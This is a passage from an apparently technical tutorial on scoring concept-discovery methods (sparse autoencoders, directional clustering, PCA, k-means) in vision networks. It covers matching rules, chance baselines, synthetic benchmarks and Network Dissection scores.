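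Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore compute the covariance and variance using only patches that contain the concept. In these patches, the amount of concept 0 still varies between 2.75 and 5, but the amounts of the other two concepts vary independently of it, so the extra covariance disappears. With the true amounts as *z*, the estimator restricted to these patches matched the true directions, which the researchers describe as "perfect alignment". The unrestricted estimator was less reliable. With 2,000 patches per concept, sampling error should lower the cosine by well under 0.01.

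This correction relies on independence within the group, which the synthetic data has by design but photographs may not. Among patches that all contain snow, for example, deeper snow might hide more of the branches, so the estimated snow direction would partly represent "fewer branches".

An actual run has no true amounts, so *z* comes from the discovered decoding direction, and errors in that direction carry over to the estimated encoding direction. In the two-dimensional example, reading the concept with (1, 0) gives an estimated encoding direction of (1, 0.29) instead of (1, 0), if the amounts are independent and equally variable. Confirming that **w** has a dot product of 1 with **ŝ** doesn't test the pair, because the formula guarantees that result for any **w** whose readings vary.

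A more useful constraint is filter-signal orthogonality, a loss term that Doumanoglou and colleagues added to penalise any overlap between one concept's decoding direction and another's encoding direction.

### What the toy experiment found

In the full test, the method received the patches and the trained classifier, with no concept labels. It learned three detectors, each consisting of a decoding direction and a threshold. The authors scored each detector against each concept by IoU, here the number of patches where the detector fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true:

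| Detector | Concept 0 | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The detectors have an arbitrary order, so it doesn't matter that detector 0 found concept 1. Every concept has one perfect detector.

The readings can contain errors even when the IoU is perfect. The largest amount for an absent concept is 2.25 and the smallest for a present one is 2.75, which leaves a gap of 0.5 for the threshold. A reading could include almost 0.1 of a distractor, adding at most 0.5, and the detector would still classify every patch correctly.

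Once the average was subtracted from both the readings and the true amounts to remove the constant offset, the root mean squared error between them was 0.06. The true amounts have a standard deviation of 1.45, so the readings account for about 99.8% of their variance. The decoding directions were also perpendicular to both distractors, although no loss term required this directly.

The encoding directions also matched the true ones when the readings came from the learned detectors. The paper gives these cosines only in a chart, which makes them harder to compare with other methods' results.

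Removing the filter-signal orthogonality term raised the error of the readings from 0.06 to 0.31 and made the encoding directions less accurate. Readings with an error of 0.31 still account for about 95% of the variance, so a correlation would have made the two versions look similar.

### Matching discovered directions to true ones

With three concepts, an evaluator can see the matches by inspection. Larger tests need a rule for deciding which discovered direction to compare with which true one, and different rules can give very different scores for the same result. Suppose a method returns three directions with these cosines:

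| Discovered direction | True concept 1 | True concept 2 | True concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Nearest-neighbour scoring averages the highest cosine for each discovered direction. The result here is high, (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80)/3 = 0.88, even though A and B are both versions of concept 1 and no direction matches concept 2.

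One-to-one matching pairs each true concept with only one direction. The best assignment pairs A with concept 1, B with concept 2 and C with concept 3, for an average of (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.80)/3 = 0.68. Evaluators usually find the assignment with the highest total using the Hungarian algorithm. Repeatedly taking the best remaining pair can give a lower total. Suppose one direction has cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 with two concepts, and another has 0.85 and 0.10 with the same two. Taking the 0.90 first leaves only the 0.10, for a total of 1.00, while the other assignment gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65.

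Nearest-neighbour scoring can also start from the true concepts. This gives 0.68 in the table too, because concept 2 has no good match. But it fails when a method merges concepts. If the directions for snow and fir trees are at right angles and a method returns only their sum, the sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the evaluator would count it twice.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a large synthetic benchmark for SAEs, use one-to-one matching for their main recovery score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). With *L* discovered directions and *N* true ones, it is

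MCC = (1 / min(*L*, *N*)) × Σ |cos(**v**ⱼ, **s**ᵢ)|,

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. Despite the name, this version averages cosines between directions. Other researchers use the same name for the average correlation between true and recovered amounts, so an evaluator should state which one she computed.

The score divides by the smaller of the two counts, so unmatched directions and concepts don't affect it. A method that returned one perfect direction for a dataset of 1,000 concepts would score 1, and so would a method that returned all 1,000 along with 9,000 meaningless ones. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a direction and its opposite get the same score. This suits PCA, which returns directions with an arbitrary sign, but it is too lenient for a method that allows only positive amounts, since such a method can't use the reverse of "snow" to add snow.

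Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, which is the number of different true concepts that are the best match for at least one discovered direction, divided by the number of discovered directions. In the table above it is 2/3 because two of the three directions have the same best match. The individual match scores are also worth reporting, since an average of 0.68 could come from three mediocre matches or, as here, from two good ones and a miss.

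### Scoring when a unit fires

An accurate direction doesn't guarantee that a unit responds to the right inputs. The dog latent described earlier, which doesn't activate on dalmatians, could still have a cosine similarity of 1 with the true dog direction. An evaluator can detect this failure by comparing the patches that activate the unit with those that contain the concept.

Precision is the share of the unit's firings that occur when the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's appearances for which the unit fires. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

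Suppose a concept is present in 2,000 of 6,000 patches, and a unit fires on 1,500 patches, 1,200 of them correctly. Precision is 0.80, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.69. IoU is 1,200/2,300, or 0.52. IoU always equals F1/(2 − F1), so they rank units identically, but an IoU score can't be compared directly with an F1 score.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction, then compute the latent's precision, recall and F1 as a detector of that feature. They count a latent as firing whenever its activation is above 0. This rule works on their data because an absent feature has an amount of exactly 0. It would fail on the toy data, where an "absent" concept can have an amount of up to 2.25. Even a perfect reading of the amounts would be above 0 on practically every patch, giving a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3. The toy data need a threshold near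 2.5, and the evaluator should set it by the same procedure for every method she compares.

### What chance alone would give

All of these scores can be fairly good even for directions unrelated to the concepts. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in *D* dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*D*. But a discovery method returns many directions, and nearest-neighbour scoring keeps only the closest one to each true concept, so chance alone can produce a larger cosine.

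For large *D*, the cosine multiplied by √*D* behaves roughly like a standard Gaussian, which exceeds a value *t* with a probability of roughly exp(−*t*²/2). Among *M* attempts, the largest value should lie near the point where *M* exp(−*t*²/2) = 1, which is *t* = √(2 ln *M*). The best of *M* random directions therefore has a cosine of about

√(2 ln *M* / *D*).

For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average best cosine with the true directions is roughly 0.40, so an SAE of that size that scores 0.40 may have learned nothing about them. The chance level is much lower in larger spaces, about 0.14 for the same 3,200 directions in 768 dimensions. It rises slowly with the number of directions, from 0.30 for 100 directions to 0.40 for 3,200 in 100 dimensions, so a bigger dictionary can score higher without matching the true directions any better than chance would.

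The formula tends to overestimate. A more exact calculation gives about 0.35 for the 100-dimensional example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has 16,384 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, provides a rough check. The formula gives a cosine of 0.16 between each direction and its closest neighbour, and the reported average is about 0.15.

The formula is too inaccurate to use for small tests. With three random directions in eight dimensions, it gives 0.52, but the expected cosine of the best one is about 0.30. Even 0.30 is too low for the toy experiment, because the embeddings vary in only five of the eight dimensions and most methods would search only those five. Within them, the best of three random directions has an expected cosine of 0.39. It is safest to draw random directions from the space in which the activations vary and run them through the same matching and scoring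 code as the discovered directions.

Chance-level scores for a unit's firing depend on how common the concept is. A unit that fires on every patch has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the concept's frequency. In the toy data, where each concept occurs in a third of patches, this unit gets an F1 of 0.50 and an IoU of 0.33. For a concept in 1% of patches, its F1 would be 0.02. An F1 averaged over common and rare concepts therefore needs a baseline for each concept.

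Correlations between readings and true amounts also need a baseline. A random projection picks up a little of every concept, so its readings correlate with the true amounts, and collecting more data doesn't remove that correlation.

### How much the toy experiment proves

The toy result is far above chance. It shows that the method's loss terms can work together and that the optimiser can find the right answer. A failure would have been serious, because the data satisfy almost every assumption the method makes. The data follow the method's linear equation without noise. Each patch contains exactly one concept, which is the structure directional clustering is designed to find. There are fewer concepts and distractors than dimensions, so perfect decoding directions exist. The method also learned exactly as many detectors as there were concepts, a number that nobody knows for a real network.

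The comparison with other methods is weaker. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that PCA, NMF and k-means cannot recover these directions, but they did not test any of the three. The argument holds for PCA because the true directions are at oblique angles to each other, and for NMF because of the directions' negative coordinates and the offset. But it shows only that these two methods can't recover the directions exactly, not how close they would come.

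For k-means, the gap is easy to estimate. If its clusters matched the three concepts exactly, then after subtracting the overall mean, the centre for concept 0 would point along **s**₀ − 0.5**s**₁ − 0.5**s**₂, and the centres' cosines with the true directions would all be about 0.67. The directions would be wrong, but their cosines would be well above the 0.39 expected by chance. The difference between the average embeddings with and without a concept has the same direction, so even an analyst with perfect labels would get 0.67 here. Either figure would have been more informative than the argument. ICA would have been worth running too. The concept amounts have a pairwise correlation of −0.40, which violates ICA's independence condition, but it is hard to predict how much this would hurt recovery.

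The paper also leaves comparisons with SAEs to future work, and these data are poorly suited to one. All three concepts and both distractors have a positive amount in nearly every patch, so none of them is sparse in the sense an SAE requires. An SAE's failure here would be weak evidence about how it behaves on sparse data, just as the success of directional clustering is weak evidence about how it behaves on patches that contain several concepts.

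The paper lists one set of random directions for this experiment, and a different draw could be easier or harder depending on the angles. The method also has many settings, including target values for several loss terms, and training ran for 10,000 epochs in one stage and 20,000 in another. Anyone repeating the test should fix these settings in advance and report the spread of scores over many draws. It would also help to change one convenient feature at a time, such as by closing the gap between "absent" and "present" amounts or using five detectors instead of three. Finding the right directions under those changes would be considerably stronger evidence for the method than a perfect score on the original data.

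## Making synthetic data realistic, and how far its results carry

An evaluator can make a test like the toy experiment more realistic in two ways. She can draw artificial images whose contents she knows and pass them through a trained network, or she can keep computing the activations directly and give them more of the properties she expects in a real layer.

A researcher who generates synthetic activations knows every concept direction and how much of each concept every activation contains, but if she generates synthetic images instead, she knows only what she drew, such as a cross or a red square. The network may store the cross along one direction, spread it over several, merge it with another shape or discard it, so a discovery method that finds no cross direction could be right.

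### Images with known contents

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, built a dataset of simple drawings in which each of 15 shapes has a 50% chance of appearing, in a random colour and position. A network learns to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that all depend only on the first five shapes. One label is "yes" whenever shape 3 is present. Another is "yes" when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present. Knowing whether shape 2 is present doesn't help predict that label unless you also know about shape 3, so a method that ranks concepts by their separate effects on the label could miss both shapes.

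The paper's own method looks for directions that preserve the information behind the network's predictions. The paper compared it with PCA, k-means and two versions of ACE, which clusters pieces of images. Each method returned five directions. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten image patches closest to each direction and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so eight students judged each method.

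| Method | Relevant shapes found, of 5 | Answers matching the majority, of 5 | Automated alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.86 |
| ACE, square patches | 3.00 | 4.63 | 0.74 |
| ACE, irregular segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not reported |

The automated score needs no participants. It takes an image's highest projection onto a direction and measures how accurately a threshold on that number predicts whether a given shape is present. It then picks the most accurate direction for each relevant shape and averages those accuracies. Guessing would score 0.5, because each shape appears in half of the images.

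The k-means row shows that people can agree on what a direction represents even when it isn't one of the concepts the evaluator had in mind. Yeh and colleagues attribute the other methods' errors to duplicate directions, directions that mix two shapes, and shapes that don't affect the labels. But a method that finds an irrelevant shape may still have recovered something the network represents. Picking five of the 15 shapes at random would find 1.67 relevant ones on average, and even the weakest method did better. The winning method was also the only one that optimised its directions to preserve the network's predictions, an advantage in this test. Its perfect score is good evidence that it finds shapes that matter to the labels, but weaker evidence that it recovers whatever the network represents.

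Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, regenerated this dataset, with 18,000 training and 2,000 test images, to evaluate a system called BotCL. BotCL learns its concepts and its classifier together, so it doesn't explain a network that someone has already trained. For each concept it produces a map of where the concept appears in the image. The main score, coverage, is the share of images in which this map overlaps a given shape, among the test images where the concept is active. The evaluators then assign concepts to the five relevant shapes so that the total coverage is as high as possible. With 15 concepts, the results were:

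| Method | Completeness (covers its shape) | Purity (covers only one shape) | Distinctiveness (differs from other concepts) | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 0.998 |
| k-means | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.272 | 0.747 |
| ACE | 0.614 | 0.221 | 0.151 | not applicable |
| PCA | 0.432 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.645 |

BotCL classified almost perfectly even though many of its concepts covered more than one shape. A network can evidently solve this task without giving each shape its own concept, so the drawn shapes aren't a reliable list of what a network has learned. The ranking of methods also depends on how many concepts the evaluator allows. With five concepts instead of 15, both ACE (0.662) and k-means (0.630) had higher completeness than BotCL (0.618).

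Coverage can be misleading in two ways. First, any overlap counts, so a map that highlights the whole image would score about 0.5 for every shape. Second, the average includes only images where the concept is active, so a concept that responds to one cross in ten and to nothing else would score 1. Coverage therefore works like precision, and an evaluator should report recall with it.

Drawings of coloured shapes look nothing like the photographs most vision networks learn from. Collages of object pictures are closer, and the evaluator still knows which objects each one contains. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), a paper on making SAE dictionaries more stable, includes a collage benchmark. In any such test, labels for whole objects may be coarser than the concepts a method finds. The paper's constrained SAE, for example, separates a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws. If the only label is "rabbit",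 an ear latent will miss every rabbit whose ears are hidden, and a detailed dictionary could score lower than a crude one.

All of these image tests are easier to interpret if, before scoring a discovery method, the evaluator trains a linear classifier on labelled activations to detect each drawn factor. If the classifier can't detect crosses in new images, they can't be read linearly from that layer, and the evaluator shouldn't penalise a discovery method for missing them. If it can, the layer contains usable information about crosses, although the network may not store it along a single direction.

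### Designing the activations

When the evaluator computes activations directly, she has to choose their statistics. Each choice tests for a different weakness.

| Property of the data | What it tests |
|---|---|
| More concepts than dimensions | whether the method copes with interference between directions |
| Many concepts present at once | whether it can separate crowded mixtures |
| Correlated concepts | whether it merges things that often occur together |
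| Hierarchy | whether a general concept still registers on its special cases |
| Varying amounts | whether it can tell weak presence from interference |
| Rare concepts | whether it finds concepts that hardly affect reconstruction |
| Distractors | whether readings ignore unrelated variation |
| A large shared offset | whether training works when activations lie far from zero |

The toy dataset has distractors and an offset but little else from this table. SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso whose recovery scores appeared in the previous section, has most of the other properties. It places 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions and generates each activation in four steps:

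1. **Presence.** The generator draws one Gaussian number per concept, and the concept is present if the number exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.25 for a concept with a frequency of 40% and 3.29 for one with a frequency of 0.05%, the two ends of the benchmark's range. Correlations between the Gaussian numbers make some concepts occur together.
2. **Amounts.** Each present concept gets a random amount, with an average between 4 and 5.
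3. **Hierarchy.** Two thirds of the concepts belong to 128 family trees. The generator removes any concept whose parent is absent and keeps at most one child per parent. "Golden retriever" then never occurs without "dog", and an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child's amount also rises and falls with its parent's.
4. **Sum.** The generator multiplies each concept's direction by its amount, adds the results together and adds a small offset.

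On average, 34 concepts are present at once. A single GPU produces about 300,000 activations per second, so an evaluator can repeat an experiment under many settings.

Changing one property of synthetic data can accidentally change another. If "golden retriever" has a 1% chance of being present and "dog" has a 10% chance, removing every golden retriever that appears without a dog lowers the frequency of "golden retriever" to about 0.1%. An evaluator who added a hierarchy this way would also make concepts rarer, and couldn't tell which change worsened the method's results. SynthSAEBench compensates by first drawing "golden retriever" with a probability of 10%, which brings its final frequency back to about 1%.

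The benchmark's correlations outside the family trees are weak. Its formulas imply that the Gaussian numbers of two randomly chosen concepts typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. Even the strongest setting that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried gives only about 0.08, because the generator scales down anything stronger. They found that stronger correlations raised explained variance for most SAE types and slightly lowered F1, but correlations this small provide little evidence about concepts as closely linked as snow and fir trees. The benchmark also has no noise and no distractors that vary in every activation.

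### What SynthSAEBench found

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. A standard SAE's training loss penalizes large latent activations. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of latents per input on average, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activation from only its first 128 latents, its first 512 and so on, which encourages general concepts to appear in the earliest latents. Matching Pursuit selects latents one at a time. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, because they assume that real networks contain more concepts than an SAE has latents.

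No type of SAE came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a peak F1 of 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Linear classifiers trained with labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so the activations contained most of the information needed to detect those concepts. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers because they used a tuned threshold for each concept, whereas an SAE latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. Tuning the latents' thresholds as well would show how much of the gap comes from the directions themselves.

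Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision. An SAE that can use only 15 latents for an activation containing 34 concepts has to leave many out. If it can use 45, some of them can respond to interference. Two SAEs with different numbers of active latents may therefore differ in F1 even if their directions are equally good, so a fair comparison tests both at a range of sparsity levels.

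A Matching Pursuit SAE finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. It explained more variance than any other type of SAE but had poor recovery and F1 scores. Reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increases the overlap between concepts, lowered explained variance for the other types. It raised explained variance for Matching Pursuit but made its recovery worse.

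In a small space, a large dictionary can reconstruct much of an activation even if all of its directions are wrong. For a rough estimate, suppose an SAE's 4,096 directions are random and unrelated to the concepts. In 256 dimensions, the best-fitting direction typically has a cosine of about 0.23 with a given activation, so subtracting its contribution removes about 5% of the squared length. If later steps worked equally well, 25 steps would remove about 70%. In 1,536 dimensions, the best cosine is only about 0.09, and 25 steps would remove about 20%.

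Varying the amounts more widely also improved direction recovery but lowered F1 for every type, because weak concepts became hard to distinguish from interference. These two scores often move together, but here an evaluator who reported only one would get the wrong idea of what had changed.

### Good reconstruction with almost no recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a wider gap between reconstruction and recovery. They placed 3,200 random concept directions in 100 dimensions. In the simpler of two settings, every concept had the same 0.625% chance of being present, so each activation contained 20 concepts on average. The SAEs were given the matching number of latents (3,200) and target number of active latents (20), although nobody knows the right values for a real network.

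BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. This is less surprising given the calculation for Matching Pursuit, which shows that 20 well-chosen random directions could explain roughly 90% of an activation at the chance-level cosine of about 0.35 for a dictionary of this size. Explained variance should therefore be compared with a random baseline, just as recovery scores should.

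The exception was TopK, which keeps exactly 20 latents for every input and recovered 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this strict limit makes it harder for the optimiser to find alternative solutions. That may be right, but the limit doesn't match the data better. The true number of concepts varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK failed even though it can follow that variation.

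They also call TopK's success an artifact of the simplified setup, which is harder to accept. Their evidence comes from a real language model, where TopK SAEs with some weights frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard metrics. But they also argue that these metrics can't show whether an SAE has recovered the true directions. If so, the similar scores are not evidence that TopK failed to recover them.

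In the second setting, concept frequencies ranged from about 6% to 3 in a million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

How bad this is depends on what the evaluator needs. Under the paper's frequency distribution, the most frequent 8% of concepts account for about 55% of appearances, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. TopK's dictionary could therefore cover nearly everything in a typical activation. Someone looking for a rare shortcut, such as the time stamp on 1% of melanoma images, needs to count the concepts found rather than the appearances covered. In these data, a concept with a frequency of 1% is just inside the most frequent fifth, so TopK would probably find it and the other three would probably miss it.

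### Was the test solvable?

The failures matter less if no method could have recovered the concepts. A standard rule from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, compares the number of dimensions with *k* ln(*N*/*k*), where *N* is the number of concepts and *k* the number present. For 20 concepts out of 3,200, this is 20 × ln 160, or about 102, slightly more than the data's 100 dimensions.

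By that rule the test is borderline, but the rule leaves out a constant that depends on the algorithm. For the most common efficient method and random directions, the constant is about 2, so the method would need roughly 200 dimensions to find the amounts reliably. The spark condition is met with only 100 dimensions. Any 100 random directions in that space are linearly independent, so the spark is 101, well above the 40 needed to make a combination of 20 concepts unique. But finding that combination by trial and error could mean checking about 5 × 10⁵¹ possibilities.

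Both rules assume known directions and concern the amounts in a single activation. Learning the directions is a different problem, because a method can combine information from many activations. In the simpler setting, TopK's 99.9% shows that the data contained the information needed to learn the directions, so the other three types failed to extract it.

The amounts remain difficult to read even with perfect directions. The table compares the two benchmarks for an evaluator who knows every true direction and projects the activation onto each one. The last two rows are estimates that treat the directions as random and the amounts as roughly equal.

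| | Korznikov and colleagues' test | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Present on average | 20 | 34 |
| *k* ln(*N*/*k*) | 102 | 210 |
| Typical interference, as a share of a present concept's amount | about 0.5 | about 0.2 |
| Absent concepts that read as high as a typical present one | more than 50 | practically none |

In the 100-dimensional data, more concepts falsely appear to be present than are actually present. SynthSAEBench has more concepts and a more complicated structure, yet it is much easier to tell which of its concepts are present. The interference is roughly √(*k*/*D*), where *k* is the number of active concepts and *D* is the number of dimensions, and an evaluator should calculate it before choosing a setting. A more realistic setting can have more dimensions per active concept, which reduces interference, so it may not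 be harder than the one Korznikov and colleagues used, although they write that it could only be harder.

They also trained the same four types on SynthSAEBench, but their results are hard to reconcile with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. TopK again had the highest average cosine between true and learned directions, at 0.64 or 0.83 depending on how many latents were active. Matryoshka had the lowest, at 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best at recovery, although they didn't test plain TopK. The two groups used different matching scores and training settings. Evidently, rankings on a shared dataset are comparable only if researchers also use the same training procedure and score.

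### The case for and against synthetic tests

The main objection to synthetic data is that it often builds in the assumptions of the method being tested. Doumanoglou and colleagues generated their toy activations from the same equation their method is based on. Yeh and colleagues' test rewarded finding shapes that affect labels, which is what their method searches for. SynthSAEBench is not tied to any single type of SAE, but like SAEs, it assumes that concepts are linear directions and that only a few are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of concepts, strength of correlation or depth of hierarchy, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

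They argue that even a favourable test can expose failures, because an SAE that can't recover concepts that are linear by construction has little chance on a real network. They also point out that their benchmark reproduces patterns already seen in language models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs do well on concept-based tests despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but does poorly on those tests, and classifiers trained with labels outperform SAEs.

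These parallels are evidence, though some are less surprising than others. The designers included a hierarchy because they knew that SAEs struggle with it, so trouble with hierarchy doesn't independently confirm the design. The Matching Pursuit result is more persuasive because no part of the generator was designed to target that method. But all of these comparisons involve language models, so applying them to vision requires a further inference.

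The argument that SAEs have little hope on real networks if they fail on SynthSAEBench also assumes that real activations are at least as difficult in every relevant way. But SynthSAEBench estimates that its directions overlap more than trillions of concepts would in a large language model of modern width, so in this respect the benchmark is harder. The comparison is fairer for vision, where 768 dimensions is a common size.

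Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and conclude that SAEs are limited by their design and training, not by the linear representation hypothesis being false. Their results don't establish this. They show that SAEs can fail even when the hypothesis holds, so a failure on a real network doesn't prove the hypothesis false. But it could still be false for that network, and SAEs would then be limited both by that and by their design and training.

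A study of dead latents, which never activate on any input, makes a stronger case for synthetic data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked why identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on some networks and a large majority on others, including many vision models. They suspected the shared offset. Before training, a latent's input is the dot product of its reading direction **w** with the activation, which splits into two parts:

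**w** · **x** = **w** · **μ** + **w** · (**x** − **μ**),

where **μ** is the average activation. The first part is the same for every image. If it is negative enough, the second part can never bring the total above zero, and the latent is dead before training starts. The severity depends on γ, the length of **μ** divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 inputs, the predicted share of latents that die in this way is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This is practically zero when γ = 1 and about 39% when γ = 15.

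Synthetic activations with a controlled γ followed this curve closely. Simon and colleagues then measured γ in 454 model-layer combinations, covering vision, language, proteins and genomes. Its rank correlation with the share of latents that die in this way was 0.82. They then removed the cause by subtracting the average activation before training. In AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, this reduced the share of dead latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. On the vision transformer DINOv3, the resulting SAE also had more monosemantic latents.

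The synthetic result carried over because researchers can measure and change γ in a real network without knowing any true concepts. SynthSAEBench would not have revealed the problem, because its offset has a length of 0.5 while its activations have an average length of 28. An SAE could therefore do well on the benchmark and still lose most of its latents on a vision network.

### What a pass or a failure justifies

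Passing a synthetic test shows that the code works and that the method can find the right directions in data with the same statistics as the test data, but not that the directions it finds in a real network are ones the network actually uses. A pass is stronger evidence if simpler methods fail on the same data.

A failure can disprove a general claim. For example, three SAE types failed in Korznikov and colleagues' simpler setting, so good reconstruction with few active latents does not guarantee recovery. To blame the method, though, an evaluator has to show that the concepts were recoverable, for example by finding them with another method. To predict the same failure on a real network, the evaluator also needs evidence that the network has the property that caused the failure.

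A researcher can measure some properties of her network's activations directly and copy them into the synthetic data, including the number of dimensions, the average activation, the typical length and how the variance is spread across directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, matched the length of their synthetic activations to that of a layer in a small language model. She can't measure the number of concepts, their frequencies or their correlations without already knowing the concepts, so she should test a wide range of values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied several settings this way, and Matryoshka almost always kept its lead in F1 and Matching Pursuit its lead in reconstruction. If the better method changes from one plausible setting to another, she can't use synthetic data to choose a method for her network.

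## Scoring directions on a real network against labelled images

An evaluator can compare directions in a real network with photographs in which people have labelled each pixel. If a direction picks out the pixels that annotators marked "sky" and few others, "sky" is a reasonable name for it. Most scores on real vision networks start from this comparison.

### The Network Dissection procedure

Bau and colleagues introduced the standard version, Network Dissection, in 2017, along with a labelled dataset called Broden. Broden has about 63,000 images and 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. They used it to name single neurons, but the procedure works for any direction:

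1. **Project.** Take the dot product of each patch embedding with the decoding direction. A 7 × 7 grid of embeddings gives a 7 × 7 grid of readings.
2. **Set a threshold.** Bau and colleagues chose each neuron's threshold so that it fired on the top 0.5% of positions. Directional clustering learns a threshold for each direction.
3. **Upsample.** Enlarge the grid to the size of the label map and mark the pixels where the unit fires.
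4. **Compare.** For each label, compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the labelled ones across the whole dataset.
5. **Name.** Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count the unit as interpretable if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels, annotators labelled 5,000 pixels "sky", and 300 pixels are in both groups. The IoU is 300/5,700, or 0.053, which is above the 0.04 threshold, so the unit passes as a sky detector. But only 30% of the pixels it fires on are sky (its precision), and it fires on only 6% of the sky pixels (its recall). A unit that fires on every pixel would also pass for any label that covers more than 4% of the dataset.

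The same cut-off can be too strict for a unit that rarely fires. If a unit fires on 0.5% of pixels and is right every time, its IoU with a label that covers 20% of pixels is 0.5/20, or 0.025, so it fails. The coarse grid also limits the score. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid is 32 pixels wide, so a detector that marks whole cells can't score above 0.25 on a lamp post 8 pixels wide.

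### Scores for a whole set of directions

Counting the units above 0.04 treats an IoU of 0.05 and one of 0.50 as equal, and another cut-off could change the ranking. In 2023, Doumanoglou and colleagues proposed two scores that use every cut-off ξ from 0 to 1:

S¹ = ∫₀¹ (number of units with IoU ≥ ξ) dξ,

S² = ∫₀¹ (number of different labels among those units) dξ.

S¹ is the sum of all the units' IoUs, because a unit with an IoU of 0.30 counts at every cut-off up to 0.30 and so adds exactly 0.30 to the integral. S² is the same sum with only the best unit for each label. If two units labelled "sky" have IoUs of 0.30 and 0.20 and one labelled "tree" has 0.10, S¹ is 0.60 and S² is 0.40.

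The researchers choose each unit's label on one part of the dataset and measure its IoU on another, because the best of 1,197 labels will have an inflated IoU on the images used to choose it. S¹ tends to grow with the number of units, so it can only be compared between sets of the same size. Dividing it by the number of units gives the mean IoU.

Doumanoglou and colleagues' 2025 paper added two scores that need no labels. Coverage is the share of patches on which at least one detector fires, and redundancy is the average number of detectors that fire on a patch. Dividing redundancy by the number of directions gives the share of patches on which a detector fires on average, which is worth checking before comparing the other scores.

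### Five classifiers and more than one winner

The 2025 study applied directional clustering to the last convolutional layer of five image classifiers. It used Broden images without their labels, or an extended version of Broden with 210 actions for a network trained on short videos. The baselines were PCA, NMF and the network's own neurons. Each method returned 75%, 87.5% or 100% as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

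The clustering method has two variants, which differ in the loss term that moves every patch to a point where all the detectors are undecided. The unconstrained variant takes the shortest path there, and the constrained variant moves only along the estimated encoding directions. These are the results for the unconstrained variant and its baselines at 87.5%:

| Network and method | Coverage | Redundancy | Precision | Recall | S¹ | S² |
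|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet18, 448 directions** | | | | | | |
| PCA | 0.75 | 8.89 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 18.06 | 5.62 |
| NMF | 0.51 | 1.79 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 31.77 | 18.16 |
| Directional clustering | 0.86 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 47.50 | 32.07 |
| **EfficientNet, 1,120 directions** | | | | | | |
| PCA | 0.67 | 24.70 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 42.33 | 2.70 |
| Directional clustering | 0.85 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 31.36 | 16.54 |

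NMF is missing for EfficientNet because that network's activations can be negative.

On ResNet18, a scene classifier, directional clustering has the best result on every score in the table. On EfficientNet, PCA's S¹ is a third higher than directional clustering's, but its S² is only a sixth as high. S² counts each label once, so the two scores would be equal if all of a method's units had different labels. PCA's S² is only 6% of its S¹, compared with 53% for directional clustering. An evaluator who reported only S¹ would therefore recommend PCA for EfficientNet, even though many of its units share the same few labels.

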